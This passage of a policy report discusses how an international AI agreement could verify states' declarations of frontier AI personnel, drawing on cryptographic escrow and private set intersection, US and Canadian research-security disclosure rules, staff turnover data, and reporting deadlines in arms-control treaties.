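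The state hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. It gives this top hash to the verification body. The state can later show the body a single entry, along with the few other hashes needed to recalculate the top one. If the result matches, the entry was in the file when the state handed over the top hash. For a file of 1,400 people, showing one entry would require 11 hashes and reveal nothing about the 1,399 other people.

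The state can also prove that something was not in the file. Philippe and colleagues laid a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, over North Korea and gave each point a fixed place in the calculation, even if there was nothing there to declare. If the United States suspected a site, North Korea could open the place for that point and show whether it had declared anything there. People have no coordinates, but a formula could assign each person a place based on her name and date of birth. There would be too many empty places to store, but Philippe and colleagues say that other data structures can handle this.

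Hashing alone would not hide the names. Although nobody can work backwards from a hash to the original text, as Scher and Thiergart explain, anyone could hash every name on Google's contributor list and look for matches. Philippe and colleagues propose preventing such guessing by adding a secret random number to each entry. The "Warhead Passport" in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), also still a proposal, would use cryptography to track warheads without exposing military secrets.

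Giving the names to the verification body, as resolution 1441 required of Iraq, makes it much easier to find people missing from the declaration. The body can compare the whole file with contributor lists and other records without telling the state whom it is looking for. But under the revised MIRI draft, the American and Chinese governments would get the names too unless the parties exempted personnel records from Article X.

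The most open option is for the parties to exchange names directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do for inspectors under START I, a 1991 treaty on nuclear weapons. Its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* allowed each side to list up to 400 inspectors, with their full names, dates and places of birth, and passport numbers if available. New START used similar lists. That treaty was extended for five years in February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, and has since expired.

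This is a weak precedent for naming AI engineers. The inspectors were officials who needed to enter the other country, and they received visas and diplomatic immunity in return for giving their details. An engineer on an AI list would get neither. New START's forms list launchers and bombers by unique identifier and don't record who designed them.

A sensible compromise is for the parties to exchange headcounts for each site and role, and to give names only to the verification body. A state that doesn't yet trust the body could start with a sealed file of names and open it one laboratory at a time.

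### Comparing two lists without showing them

Suppose State A has declared 1,400 people, and State B's intelligence service has the names of 40 people it believes do covered work in State A. B wants to know whether A declared them, but doesn't want to reveal whom it has identified. A doesn't want to hand over its list. *Private set intersection* is a method for finding the names that two lists share without revealing the others. The version in *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022) gives the result to only one side. It would work like this:

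1. Both states write each person's name and date of birth in the same format and turn them into a number with the same hash function.
2. Each state chooses a secret number, uses it to scramble its own list, and sends the scrambled list to the other.
3. A scrambles B's 40 entries a second time, using A's secret, and returns them in the same order.
4. B scrambles A's 1,400 entries a second time, using B's secret, and looks for its 40 entries among them.

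This works because the result is the same whichever state scrambles first. To scramble a number, a state raises it to the power of its secret, divides by a prime number that both sides know, and keeps the remainder. Take a prime of 23, secrets of 3 for A and 5 for B, and a person whose hash is 2. A calculates 2³ = 8, and B turns this into 16, the remainder when 8⁵ is divided by 23. If B goes first, it gets 9, the remainder when 2⁵ is divided by 23, and A turns this into 16 as well. A person whose hash is 3 would end up as 12, so B would not mistake her for the first person. Real systems can use primes hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can feasibly undo the scrambling.

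If B found 33 matches, it would have seven people to investigate. A would learn only that B had submitted 40 entries, and B could hide that number by adding invented names. UNMOVIC could have used such a method in 2003 to test Iraq's chemical weapons list without publishing its own count.

The method finds only exact matches. The American Physical Society (2010) lets authors print their names in simplified or traditional characters, so the same name can appear as 王伟 or 王偉, which would produce completely different hashes. One wrong digit in a birth date would also make a declared engineer look undeclared.

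Either side can enter false data, which is a more serious weakness. B could submit thousands of names from published papers to find out which researchers work on covered projects, since the standard method reveals the matches, as *DP-PSI* (2022) notes. A could add every computer scientist in the country to its list, so that all of B's suspects appeared to be declared. *Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase for Efficient Private Set Intersection* (2022) notes that even protocols designed to resist cheating cannot stop a party from substituting a false input.

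One remedy is to have someone certify the lists beforehand. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) proposes a way to check entries using a tree of hashes like the one in the escrow scheme. An AI agreement could require A to use the same sealed list it declared, and limit how many names B could submit. That would stop A from padding its list for the comparison, but could not make A declare an engineer it wanted to hide.

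### Recruiters, spies and attackers

Companies might use a leaked declaration to poach each other's staff. They can already find many of the names in contributor lists, but those lists don't show who can copy the weights or which team someone has just joined. Keeping access levels at the laboratory, and out of the declaration, would remove the information most valuable to a competitor. Scher and colleagues would require the technical body they propose to protect commercial secrets. They point to the IAEA, whose staff have a duty of confidentiality and face criminal penalties for leaks.

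Foreign intelligence services are harder to keep out because some of the inspectors may work for them. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing two practices from intelligence agencies. The first is to divide the information so that each person sees only part of it. For example, an analyst checking the Hangzhou site would see only the entries for Hangzhou. The second is to forbid recipients from passing information on without the supplier's consent.

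A government planning an attack could use the declaration to find the people it most wanted to kill. Philippe and colleagues designed their escrow because North Korea feared giving the United States a "target list" of its weapons sites, and a sealed file would give engineers similar protection. The state would open an entry only when inspectors needed it, and could keep names and work locations in separate files. But it could not make an entry secret again after inspectors had seen it.

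The people listed would lose some privacy even if nothing leaked. Scher suggests that automated checks of laboratories' work could protect privacy by involving human reviewers only when necessary. The same approach would suit personnel files. Software could compare the entries with other records and show an analyst only those that didn't match. The agreement should also set a date for deleting each entry. Under licensing, this could be a few years after the person left covered work, but under a halt it would have to be much later.

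## What research-security disclosure rules show about self-reporting

Scientists who apply for US federal grants already file an entry much like the fictional Wang Wei's, giving their name, employer, job title and recent positions. They write it themselves, and the government uses it largely to find undisclosed ties to foreign institutions, most of them Chinese. Since 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, has contacted universities and other employers about 273 scientists and found serious violations in 236 cases. The Justice Department also prosecuted academics over similar omissions, but several of its best-known cases failed.

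### The rules in the United States and Canada

In January 2021 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which told agencies to collect this information from grant applicants. It also told them to standardise their forms for first disclosures and annual updates, according to the Federal Register's *Request for Comments* (2024). The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 then set rules on "malign foreign talent recruitment programs". These schemes, sponsored mainly from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, pay or otherwise reward researchers for acts such as handing over intellectual property without permission. The leading scientists on a federally funded project must certify that they do not belong to one.

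Each of these "senior/key" people completes two forms. The first is a biographical sketch. The National Science Foundation's *Common Form for the Biographical Sketch* (2023) covers education, publications and any outside posts of the past three years, including unpaid, visiting and honorary ones. Applicants must leave out home addresses and marital status. The second form, for "current and pending support", covers the money, equipment, laboratory space and staff supporting all of the person's research, whether the source is foreign or domestic.

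The scientist signs the sketch to confirm that it is "current, accurate, and complete", and she must do so no more than 12 months before submitting it. If she lies or leaves something out, she could face prosecution or civil claims under federal laws on false statements and false claims. The agency can also end the grant or bar her from future ones. After an award, according to NSF, she reports changes in her support in the annual project report. Under NIH's *Current and Pending (Other) Support Common Form*, she also agrees to update her disclosure whenever the agency asks.

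NIH was the last of the five largest funders to adopt the common forms, on 25 January 2026. It also requires each scientist to link an ORCID number to her account, according to MUSC's *NIH Common Forms for Biographical Sketches, Live Now* (2025). From January through May, NIH sent warnings about faulty forms instead of blocking them, according to Fritsche Lab's *NIH Common Forms (SciENcv) Playbook (2026)* (2026), an unofficial guide.

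Canada's rule is narrower. Its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern applies to funding opportunities launched since 1 May 2024. As the University of Guelph explains, federal agencies refuse a grant if the project aims to advance a listed technology and any researcher it supports has ties to a listed organisation. Those ties include affiliation, funding and in-kind support. Researchers with a named role sign a form attesting that they comply. A Canadian scientist can therefore check her affiliations against a list of names, while an American has to work out which of her dealings count as posts or support.

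Canada's funders also review a random sample of awarded grants, according to guidance from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2025). They check whether the attestations are accurate and whether applicants correctly judged if their project involved a sensitive technology. The second check can catch people who should have filed a form and didn't.

### What NIH found

*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists by 12 June 2026. NIH contacted the scientist's institution in 273 cases. In 238 of these the scientist had not disclosed a foreign affiliation, and in 197 the scientist had not disclosed a grant. About half the cases began when NIH staff noticed that a scientist's grant documents did not match published material.

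| How the case began | Cases | 2018–2019 | 2020–June 2026 | Serious violation | Scientist resigned or lost job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH staff found a discrepancy | 135 | 96 | 39 | 110 (81%) | 47 (35%) |
| Institution reported it | 85 | 20 | 65 | 75 (88%) | 46 (54%) |
| FBI referral | 53 | 42 | 11 | 51 (96%) | 29 (55%) |

Institutions reported 13% of NIH's foreign-interference cases in the first two years and 57% of those since. NIH's research integrity chief, Valdez (2025), told Congress in *NIH Testimony on Research Security and Foreign Interference* that the increase probably reflects better awareness of the rules rather than more interference. That seems right, since the total number of cases fell sharply over the same period.

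Self-reporting by institutions did not protect their scientists. More than half of the scientists reported by their own institutions resigned or lost their jobs, compared with about a third of those whom NIH staff caught. The difference may be because institutions reported mainly the worst cases, or people they had already decided to dismiss.

NIH contacted institutions about only 38% of the people in the allegations, presumably those who looked most suspicious, so the high violation rates do not mean that most scientists file false forms. According to NIH (2024), fewer than 1% of the roughly 40,000 lead scientists it funds have been linked to foreign interference concerns. That figure isn't an error rate either, because NIH has never checked everyone.

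In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that foreign interference often involves the ties that people do not disclose, so disclosures are a weak way to find it. Its report, *Research Security*, found that NIH generally does not check disclosures against outside sources before making an award unless somebody has made an allegation. NIH also doesn't ask for all past affiliations. An earlier GAO report, also titled *Research Security* and published in January 2026, found that the Defense Department and NSF compare proposals with public and commercial data. NASA, like NIH, waits for a suspicion or a report before checking.

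Some of the gaps in disclosure begin with the institutions. The inspector general of NIH's parent department surveyed 617 grant recipients in 2020 and 2021. Of those examined, 69% had failed to require their researchers to disclose at least one type of foreign interest or support, according to The Washington Times (2022). A scientist at one of these institutions could have answered every question her employer asked and still left out something NIH wanted to know.

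### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched its China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade-secret theft. It charged about two dozen academics, according to the journalist Bochen Han. An *MIT Technology Review* investigation, cited in The Star's *Why the spectre of another Trump term haunts China-born scientists* (2024), found that nearly 90% of everyone charged under the initiative was of Chinese heritage.

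Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, of hiding a post in China while he sought NASA funding. The university fired him after his arrest in February 2020. A judge acquitted him in September 2021, and he got his job back. In July 2021, the Justice Department dropped six other cases against researchers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021).

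The Justice Department arrested Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2021, partly for not disclosing in grant applications that he had acted as an "overseas expert" for the Chinese consulate. His university paid his legal costs, and a year later prosecutors conceded that they could not prove the case. The next day they agreed to dismiss 58 of 59 counts against Simon Ang of the University of Arkansas, according to Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022). Ang pleaded guilty to the remaining count, a false statement to the FBI.

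Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, faced ten charges over an undisclosed relationship with a Chinese university, and a jury convicted him on four. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions in 2022 because prosecutors had not shown that Tao schemed to deprive the funding agencies of anything, according to Thomas (2022), in *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*. An appeals court overturned the last conviction, for a false statement, in July 2024, nearly five years after his arrest. The fraud ruling was part of a pattern in which three district courts in a row held that failing to disclose a foreign affiliation is not enough for wire fraud if the researcher completed the work, as ArentFox Schiff's *The China Initiative May Have Finally Died* explains.

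Some prosecutions succeeded, and Valdez and colleagues count three convictions among NIH's cases, including that of the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber. NIH has recovered or arranged repayments of $39.6 million in 55 cases, 49 of them without any action by the Justice Department. Administrative action has worked better than prosecution, at least for recovering money.

The US Justice Department ended the China Initiative in early 2022, but scrutiny has risen again. *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) reports that Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, said at a panel in June 2026 that the country was now in "China Initiative 2.0". Fisher added that most of the new investigations had not led to charges.

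### Why people leave things out

Some omissions are lies, but the rules also make honest mistakes easy. Suppose a colleague in Shanghai sends an American scientist a box of laboratory samples. Whether she has to report them can depend on what he expects in return, which she may not know. If he expects nothing, the samples are a gift, and under NSF's *NSPM-33 Implementation Guidance Pre- and Post-award Disclosures* (2024) she does not report them. If he expects her to spend a month analysing them for a joint project, they could count as research support, which she has to declare.

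COGR, an association of research universities, complained in its *NSPM-33 Implementation Guidance Disclosure Requirements* that the rules on consulting and the difference between a "position" and an "appointment" were unclear. It also passed on faculty reports that the support form takes four to six hours to complete the first time. The official estimate for the biographical sketch is two hours. People rushing through a long form at a grant deadline will forget things.

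Honorary posts are particularly easy to forget. A visiting professorship may come with no salary, office or duties, and the holder may think of it as a compliment. NIH's conflict-of-interest rules encouraged this view for years by focusing on money. In December 2020, GAO recommended that the rules also cover non-financial interests, according to Federal News Network's *GAO worried foreign adversaries are getting their hands on NIH-funded discoveries*.

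The forms have also kept changing, so a scientist who copies last year's answers into this year's form may be answering a slightly different question. NIH added a personal certification in 2021, NSF published the common form for biographical sketches in 2023, a table issued in 2024 replaced part of the earlier guidance, and NIH switched to the common forms in 2026. Agencies' requirements still differ in places. For example, NASA bars applicants from working bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies on a project.

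Errors can also occur when scientists update their disclosures. A scientist who gains a new source of support in March may not report it to NSF until her next annual report, and by then she may have forgotten it.

Fear may discourage researchers from correcting mistakes. A scientist who notices that last year's form left out an expired visiting post ought to correct it, but doing so might start an inquiry in which she would struggle to defend herself. University officials and civil society groups told GAO that institutions may put their relationship with a funding agency ahead of defending a researcher. One of these sources said that accused researchers often do not get enough information to dispute the accusation. NIH lets individuals appeal without going through their institution, but its officials told GAO that nobody had ever done so.

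Inquiries can also be slow to close. In mid-2024, 61 NIH inquiries were still open, nearly a quarter of those begun since 2018, according to JD Supra's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers ‘Trusted Asians’ Support But Cases, Questions Linger* (2024), which also describes a chilling effect on researchers. By June 2026, the number had fallen to 26.

NIH's own figures give the clearest count of people driven out. Of the 273 scientists, 122 resigned or lost their jobs, and institutions kept another 57 off NIH grants. These figures exclude scientists who left the country before anyone accused them, or who stopped applying for federal money to avoid the forms. The rules therefore do more harm than the enforcement record suggests, but the record is not enough to estimate how much more.

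### The case for the rules

When federal prosecutor Andrew Lelling brought the case against Chen, he said that working with foreign researchers was legal but that "It is illegal to lie about it", Courthouse News reported. Although the case was unsound, the principle is sound, because an agency that doesn't know a scientist already has a full-time job in Wuhan may pay for work she has no time to do.

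Valdez told Congress that NIH closes most allegations without contacting the institution. Only active participation in a malign recruitment programme disqualifies a scientist automatically. She also noted that policies under NSPM-33 caution against applying new requirements to old conduct. University officials told GAO that the common forms had made disclosure clearer and less burdensome.

GAO's January audit partly supports the defenders on discrimination. It found that Asian scientists were more likely than others to face an NIH investigation, even after adjusting for citizenship and the year of the allegation. But the proportion of cases that ended in a serious violation did not differ significantly by race. If NIH had investigated Asian scientists on weaker evidence, a larger share of their cases should have ended without a serious violation. These findings cover only NIH, because the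 other four agencies GAO examined had no usable data on race, and they do not excuse the Justice Department's choice of cases.

### What a personnel declaration could use

The common form is worth copying in an AI agreement. Every party should use the same form and definitions, and change them rarely. Its questions should cover facts that an engineer can look up, such as her employer and permissions, and avoid anything that depends on another person's intentions. NSF's form makes the persistent identifier optional, but a declaration should make the agreement number compulsory.

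Engineers should confirm their own entries once a year, as grant applicants do, but the developer and the state should face the penalties for a false declaration. Otherwise an engineer could be prosecuted because her employer put her in the wrong role category.

The agreement also needs a correction period. NIH's months of warnings are a modest precedent, though they covered faulty forms rather than undisclosed ties. An agreement could give states six months to correct the baseline declaration and 60 days to correct each later change, with no penalty for errors they report themselves. The protection should also cover the person concerned, since NIH's record shows that a scientist can lose her job even when her institution comes forward. Protection for an entry should end once inspectors have asked about it, because otherwise a state could wait to be caught before correcting it.

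The American and Canadian rules bind people who want research grants, but most frontier AI staff work for companies that do not need such grants. The closest precedent for companies is the screening of small firms that seek federal research funds. Five agencies examined more than 28,000 proposals from these firms in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 and flagged more than 1,700 possible foreign risks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Flag More Than 1,700 Possible Foreign Risks in Research* (2026). But these firms also wanted public money, whereas a frontier developer with billions of dollars in private funding would lose nothing if NIH refused it a grant.

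Even within universities, the forms cover only senior and key people. Digital Science, a company that sells research-security tools, warned in October 2026 that the American rules may not cover the ties of short-term researchers. An AI declaration with the same limit would leave out many of the junior engineers who can change training code.

A licence to train large models could serve the same purpose as the grant. The verification body, or a national regulator, would refuse to issue or renew the licence until every covered person had confirmed their entry. The developer would then have a reason to chase missing forms, as universities do before a grant deadline.

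## Keeping the list current as people change jobs

Annual licence renewal would give a developer a reason to get every entry right once a year, but people change jobs all year round. In August 2026, four prominent researchers left Google DeepMind to launch a start-up called Discovery Loop. One was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had worked at the company for 27 years, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). If Google had confirmed its entries in July, the entries for all four would have been out of date within weeks. The number of such errors depends on how many people move and how long a state can wait before reporting each move.

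### How often AI staff move

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, measured the share of new hires at AI companies who were still there two years later. It was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a constant rate, about 11%, 12%, 18% and 20% left each year, respectively. The data come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not update. They include employees in all roles, and Meta's figure is for the whole company because its AI unit has no separate LinkedIn page.

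A year later, SignalFire (2026), again using its own tracking data, estimated that about 9% of engineers at 12 large technology companies leave each year. A loss of 20% a year is therefore at the high end, so planning for it is cautious.

The data company Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Nolan reports that DeepMind was hiring about 12 of these people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left DeepMind in the most recent 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Most of these departures were therefore to companies that an agreement would surely cover. Zeki relies on public information and may undercount. It also excludes managers and executives, some of whom would belong on a personnel declaration.

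Zeki's and SignalFire's figures do not always agree. Zeki found that Meta hired three people for each one who left in 2025. SignalFire found that it hired two in the year to August 2025, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025). The figures cover different periods and use different definitions of who counts.

Annual averages also hide sudden changes. In June 2025, Meta signed four OpenAI researchers in one day, according to anonymous sources cited by Gurman and Wagner (2025). By late August, at least eight people had left Meta's new superintelligence team, according to a Business Insider report cited by Gizmodo. Ethan Knight joined Meta from xAI and left after less than a month to return to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). Lists dated 1 July 2025 and 1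 January 2026 would probably have shown him at xAI and then at OpenAI, but never at Meta.

Press reports are a poor way to count job moves. Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows* lists 51 moves between frontier AI companies from January 2025 to late August 2026. Keenable's *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* counts only 21 over almost the same period. Even the higher count must be a small fraction of the total, because journalists write about researchers who are already well known.

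None of these sources counts moves between countries. The closest is Zeki's estimate that DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, with Mistral and Anthropic gaining most from the decline. These figures show who was hiring in the region, but not where the new staff had lived before. A verification body's first year of change notices would provide more information about cross-border moves than anyone has published so far.

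Some important moves don't appear in hiring data. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left the company. DeepMind also reassigned most of the original authors within a year, some to its Gemini models, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites. A biologist who starts training Gemini becomes a covered person without changing employer, so the agreement has to require notice of role changes too.

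### How fast a list goes out of date

Take the estimate of 5,000 covered people, and suppose that 20% of them leave in a year at a steady rate. The share of people on a list who have left after *T* years is

1 − e^(−λT)

where λ is the rate of leaving and e is about 2.718. Since 80% are still there after one year, e^(−λ) must equal 0.8, which makes λ about 0.223. After half a year, the formula gives 10.6%. A half-yearly list would therefore include about 530 people who had already left by the day before its renewal.

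The number is zero just after each renewal and then rises. The average share between renewals is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), which is 5.4%, or about 270 people, for a list renewed every six months.

If the state instead sends a change notice exactly 30 days after each departure, the only departed people still on the list are those who left in the past 30 days. Putting 30/365 into the first formula gives 1.8%, or about 90 people, and this number stays constant all year.

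| Update rule | Departed people still listed just before an update | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Annual list | 1,000 | 520 |
| Half-yearly list | 530 | 270 |
| Quarterly list | 270 | 140 |
| Notice 30 days after each departure | 90 | 90 |
| Notice 5 days after each departure | 15 | 15 |
| Daily feed from employers | 3 | Under 2 |

The first three rows assume that each list is accurate on the day it arrives. If states had 90 days to compile an annual list, it would be 15 months out of date when the next one replaced it, and would include about 1,200 people who had left.

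If employers replace everyone who leaves, the half-yearly list will also be missing about 530 new people just before renewal. These omissions are more serious than the outdated entries, because an inspector who looks for a departed engineer will find that they have left, but won't know to look for a new engineer who isn't on the list.

At fast-growing companies, far more people join than leave. Zeki estimates that research and engineering headcount has grown by about 27% a year at DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. At Anthropic's rate, a company grows by 59% in six months, so even if nobody left, 37% of its staff would have joined since the last half-yearly list. At OpenAI's rate, the figure would be 29%. An agreement should not rely on half-yearly lists alone while companies are growing this fast.

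A daily feed to an international body would be the most accurate option, and the access register described earlier could supply most of the data. But a live connection from every developer would be expensive to secure, and anyone who broke into it could see which engineers had just left, when that information would be most useful to a foreign recruiter. A reasonable compromise is for employers to update the national register daily and for the state to notify the international body of changes within 30 days.

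### Deadlines in other agreements

Arms-control treaties often require countries to report changes quickly. START I gave the United States and the Soviet Union five days to report a change in their declared weapons, and they also exchanged complete data every six months. Under New START, the U.S. government form for reporting a change in weapons data has fields for the item's identifier, the location and date of the change, and the total number of items afterwards.

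The practice of stating a new total would be worth copying. A state that had declared 1,400 people and then reported 31 arrivals and 22 departures should give a new total of 1,409. If it gave 1,412, the verification body would know that somebody had lost a notice or miscounted. The six-monthly exchange would then catch errors that had built up despite the notices.

Five days is probably too short a deadline for reporting personnel changes. A government knows when it moves a missile because it gave the order, but it learns that an engineer has resigned only when her employer reports it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state 30 days to report a change in the types of riot-control agent it holds, which is closer to what an AI agreement would need. For some chemical plants, the convention requires at least five days' notice before any activity missing from the year's plan. An AI agreement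 could also require advance notice of planned events, such as moving a whole team to a new subsidiary.

New START also set deadlines for its lists of inspectors. *New START ABA*, an article-by-article analysis of the treaty, explains that each side could list up to 300 inspectors and had to provide its first list within 25 days of the treaty's entry into force. Each side had to refresh its list every six months and could amend it in between, at most once every 45 days and with at most 30 names each time. These limits on amendments made sense because the other side could reject people on the list. A personnel declaration should not have them, because a state that hired 400 engineers in a month would then need more than a year to report them all.

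States miss deadlines even when the list is short and the subject familiar. Annual declarations for 2023 under the Chemical Weapons Convention were due on 30 March 2024. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had received 76 by then, and another 26 states reported later, so about a quarter of the states that reported were late (OPCW, 2025). If states reported a quarter of AI staff departures 90 days late, the number of departed people in the example would rise from 90 to about 160.

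A state can also stop reporting. Russia halted its New START data exchanges and notifications in early 2023, and the United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty remained in force until 5 February 2026, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. Three-year-old data on missile silos is still useful because silos don't move. If personnel notices stopped for as long, and 20% of staff left each year, almost half the people on the list would have left their jobs.

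### Who reports a move

When a worker changes jobs, her old employer is the best source of information about her departure. It knows the date, has to close her accounts, and may be glad to tell the authorities that a rival has hired her, but it may not know where she is going. The new employer knows that she has arrived and what she will do, but it won't report her if it is running a secret project. The worker knows all of this, but she has the least protection if she makes a mistake.

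Each employer should report departures and arrivals to its own national register, and each state should pass these notices on to the verification body. A person who changes jobs would only have to confirm her new country and employer. When she moves from one covered developer to another, the verification body should receive two notices with the same agreement number, one for the departure and one for the arrival. If it receives only one, either someone has failed to report or she has left covered work.

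Nuclear regulators already use paired reports to track material. An American company that ships nuclear material under international safeguards must report the transfer by the end of the next working day, and the recipient has 10 days to report receiving it, according to CustomsMobile's *Inventory change reports*, a copy of the federal rule. The NRC's *Inventory change reports* also requires details of both the shipper and the recipient. If either party fails to report, the other's report reveals the gap and shows who should have reported.

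Matching is much harder across borders. IAEA software has matched about 95% of domestic transfers automatically, but only about 25% of those between countries. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* describes a similar problem for chemical weapons inspectors, in which exporting and importing states sometimes declare different quantities of restricted chemicals. The inspectors write to the states, and OPCW (2022) gives guidance on finding the cause. People should be easier to match than chemicals, since each person has one permanent number and can't be split between shipments.

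In the example of 5,000 people, about 93 would leave each month. If they followed the pattern at DeepMind, where 60% of those leaving went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, those three companies would send arrival notices for about 56 of them. The other 37 or so might have joined another covered developer, a bank or a university, or stopped working. A small office could follow up on these unmatched departures, which would total around 450 a year and nearly all have an innocent explanation.

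Remote work makes it harder to decide which state should report a worker. Scher and colleagues mention a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The sample clause requires each state to list the people in its own jurisdiction, so the second state would have to list an employee whose employer and chips are both abroad. The employer's state should have to notify the second state about the employee.

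### A researcher who leaves to start a company

Hanna Lind, a fictional researcher, works on pre-training for a licensed developer in London. She resigns, and on 1 March 2029 the developer closes her accounts. Her contract keeps her on the payroll until 31 August but bars her from working for a competitor, an arrangement known in Britain as garden leave. Fortune (2025) reports that AI companies use "strict noncompetes" to keep elite researchers.

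If the agreement required a notice only when employment ended, Britain could wait until 30 September to report that Lind had gone. The declaration would list her as training models in London for almost seven months. The deadline should run from the day she loses access or stops covered work, whichever is later. Britain would report by 31 March that she was on leave, and send a second notice when her employment ended.

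In mid-September she moves to Toronto and sets up a company with two former colleagues. The company has no product and has trained nothing, so it is not a covered project and nobody files an arrival notice. Under the sample clause, Britain no longer has to list her because she has left its jurisdiction. Canada now has to list her because she did covered work within the past twelve months, but no Canadian official has any reason to know about that work.

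When a listed person moves from one country to another, both states could follow the agreement honestly and still lose track of them. To prevent this, the state that last listed a person should keep the entry until another state accepts it. For example, if Lind were on Britain's list and moved to Canada, she would confirm the move and name her company, the verification body would tell the Canadian register, and Britain would remove her once Canada had added her. If she instead moved to a country outside the agreement, Britain would keep the entry and mark her as abroad.

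The clause's twelve-month limit runs from her last day of access, so garden leave also uses up half of it. Her entry expires on 1 March 2030, so if her company starts its first large training run in April, she will already be off the list.

### When a start-up must declare its staff

A start-up could become a covered project once its computing reaches a threshold, such as the 10²² operations in the sample clause. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They estimate that 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach that limit.

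Well-funded start-ups can pass the thresholds much faster. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. At the mid-2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, half of that money would buy 17,600 chips. If those chips worked together as efficiently as 16 do, the company would pass the lower threshold in about 10 minutes and the higher one in 16 hours. The duty to declare should therefore begin when a company orders or rents the chips, because waiting until it finishes a training run would be far too slow.

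A computing rule would also miss a company that was still hiring or testing ideas on a few machines. The agreement could require a declaration from any employer that takes on a set number of listed people within a year. Founders should count as well as employees. A threshold of five would not have covered Discovery Loop, which had four founders, unless it hired another listed person.

A lower threshold catches more start-ups but also more employers that hired several listed people by coincidence. If the 450 people a year without an arrival notice joined 1,000 equally sized employers at random, about 11 employers would hire three or more of them, and probably none would hire five. Employers actually vary in size, and a large bank could easily hire three in a year. The rule could exclude such cases by applying only where listed people also made up at least a tenth of the technical staff.

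A company that hires enough people who have worked at frontier developers should have to file a short declaration, but not obtain a licence. A licence requirement would punish people for having worked at a frontier developer, and companies would avoid hiring them. In the declaration, the company would name its technical staff, describe its work and state how much computing power it had arranged to use. Founders could evade the rule by splitting a team among several companies or calling people consultants, so the count should include consultants and combine the staff of companies under common control. Scher suggests that intelligence agencies could use financial records to detect hiring and chip rentals, which would help find companies that don't declare.

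The trigger has no effect on companies whose founders were never on the list. SignalFire found that 2025 graduates of the top 20 American computer science programmes were twice as likely as the class of 2022 to call themselves founders. The computing rule would have to cover their companies.

Start-ups would also need to update their lists often. Fortune (2026) reports that new AI labs struggle to match the cash that established companies offer, and that staff may see the labs' shares as riskier. Barret Zoph left one of these labs, Thinking Machines, for OpenAI in January 2026 and joined DeepMind in August, according to Keenable's longer list. A company that falls below the threshold after such departures should stay covered for perhaps another six months, so that its coverage doesn't change with every resignation.

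Under licensing, people should probably stay listed for two years after they stop covered work or finish their leave, whichever is later. That would keep Lind listed until August 2031. Keeping former staff for one year would add about 450 people to the list of 5,000, and keeping them for two years would add about 900. Keeping them for ten years, the period suggested earlier for a halt, would add about 4,500 and nearly double the list, mostly with people who did not intend to train another model.

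## Checking names against payroll, insurance, visa and professional-network records

Hanna Lind's move from London to Toronto would show up in several records besides the declaration. Her old employer would stop reporting her pay to the British tax authority after August. Canada would have issued her a work permit if she needed one, and a company registry would list her as a director. She would probably also update her LinkedIn profile. A verification body could compare such records with the states' lists to look for undeclared people who seem to do covered work. Comparing records would also be the obvious way to carry out the employment monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose.

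Governments and companies keep these records to collect tax, pay pensions and fill vacancies, so they often don't fit a personnel declaration well. The state under inspection also controls many of these records.

### Payroll and tax records

American employers must report each new hire to a state agency, generally within 20 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Directory of New Hires* (2014). The agencies pass the reports to the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database that helps child-support offices trace parents who owe money. Each report gives the worker's name, address and Social Security number, and the employer's name, address and tax number, according to the paper's 2019 edition.

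The federal rules for new-hire reports don't require a job title, so a report could show that someone had joined OpenAI but not whether they trained models. The directory also omits independent contractors, as the Congressional Research Service notes. New-hire reports record only arrivals, so to spot a departure, an inspector would have to notice that someone's pay had stopped in a separate file of quarterly wages. That wage data can take up to six months to reach the officials who use it, according to the Maryland Department of Human Services' *New Hires FAQs*. Wage reports also often lack the details needed to confirm that a name matches a Social Security number.

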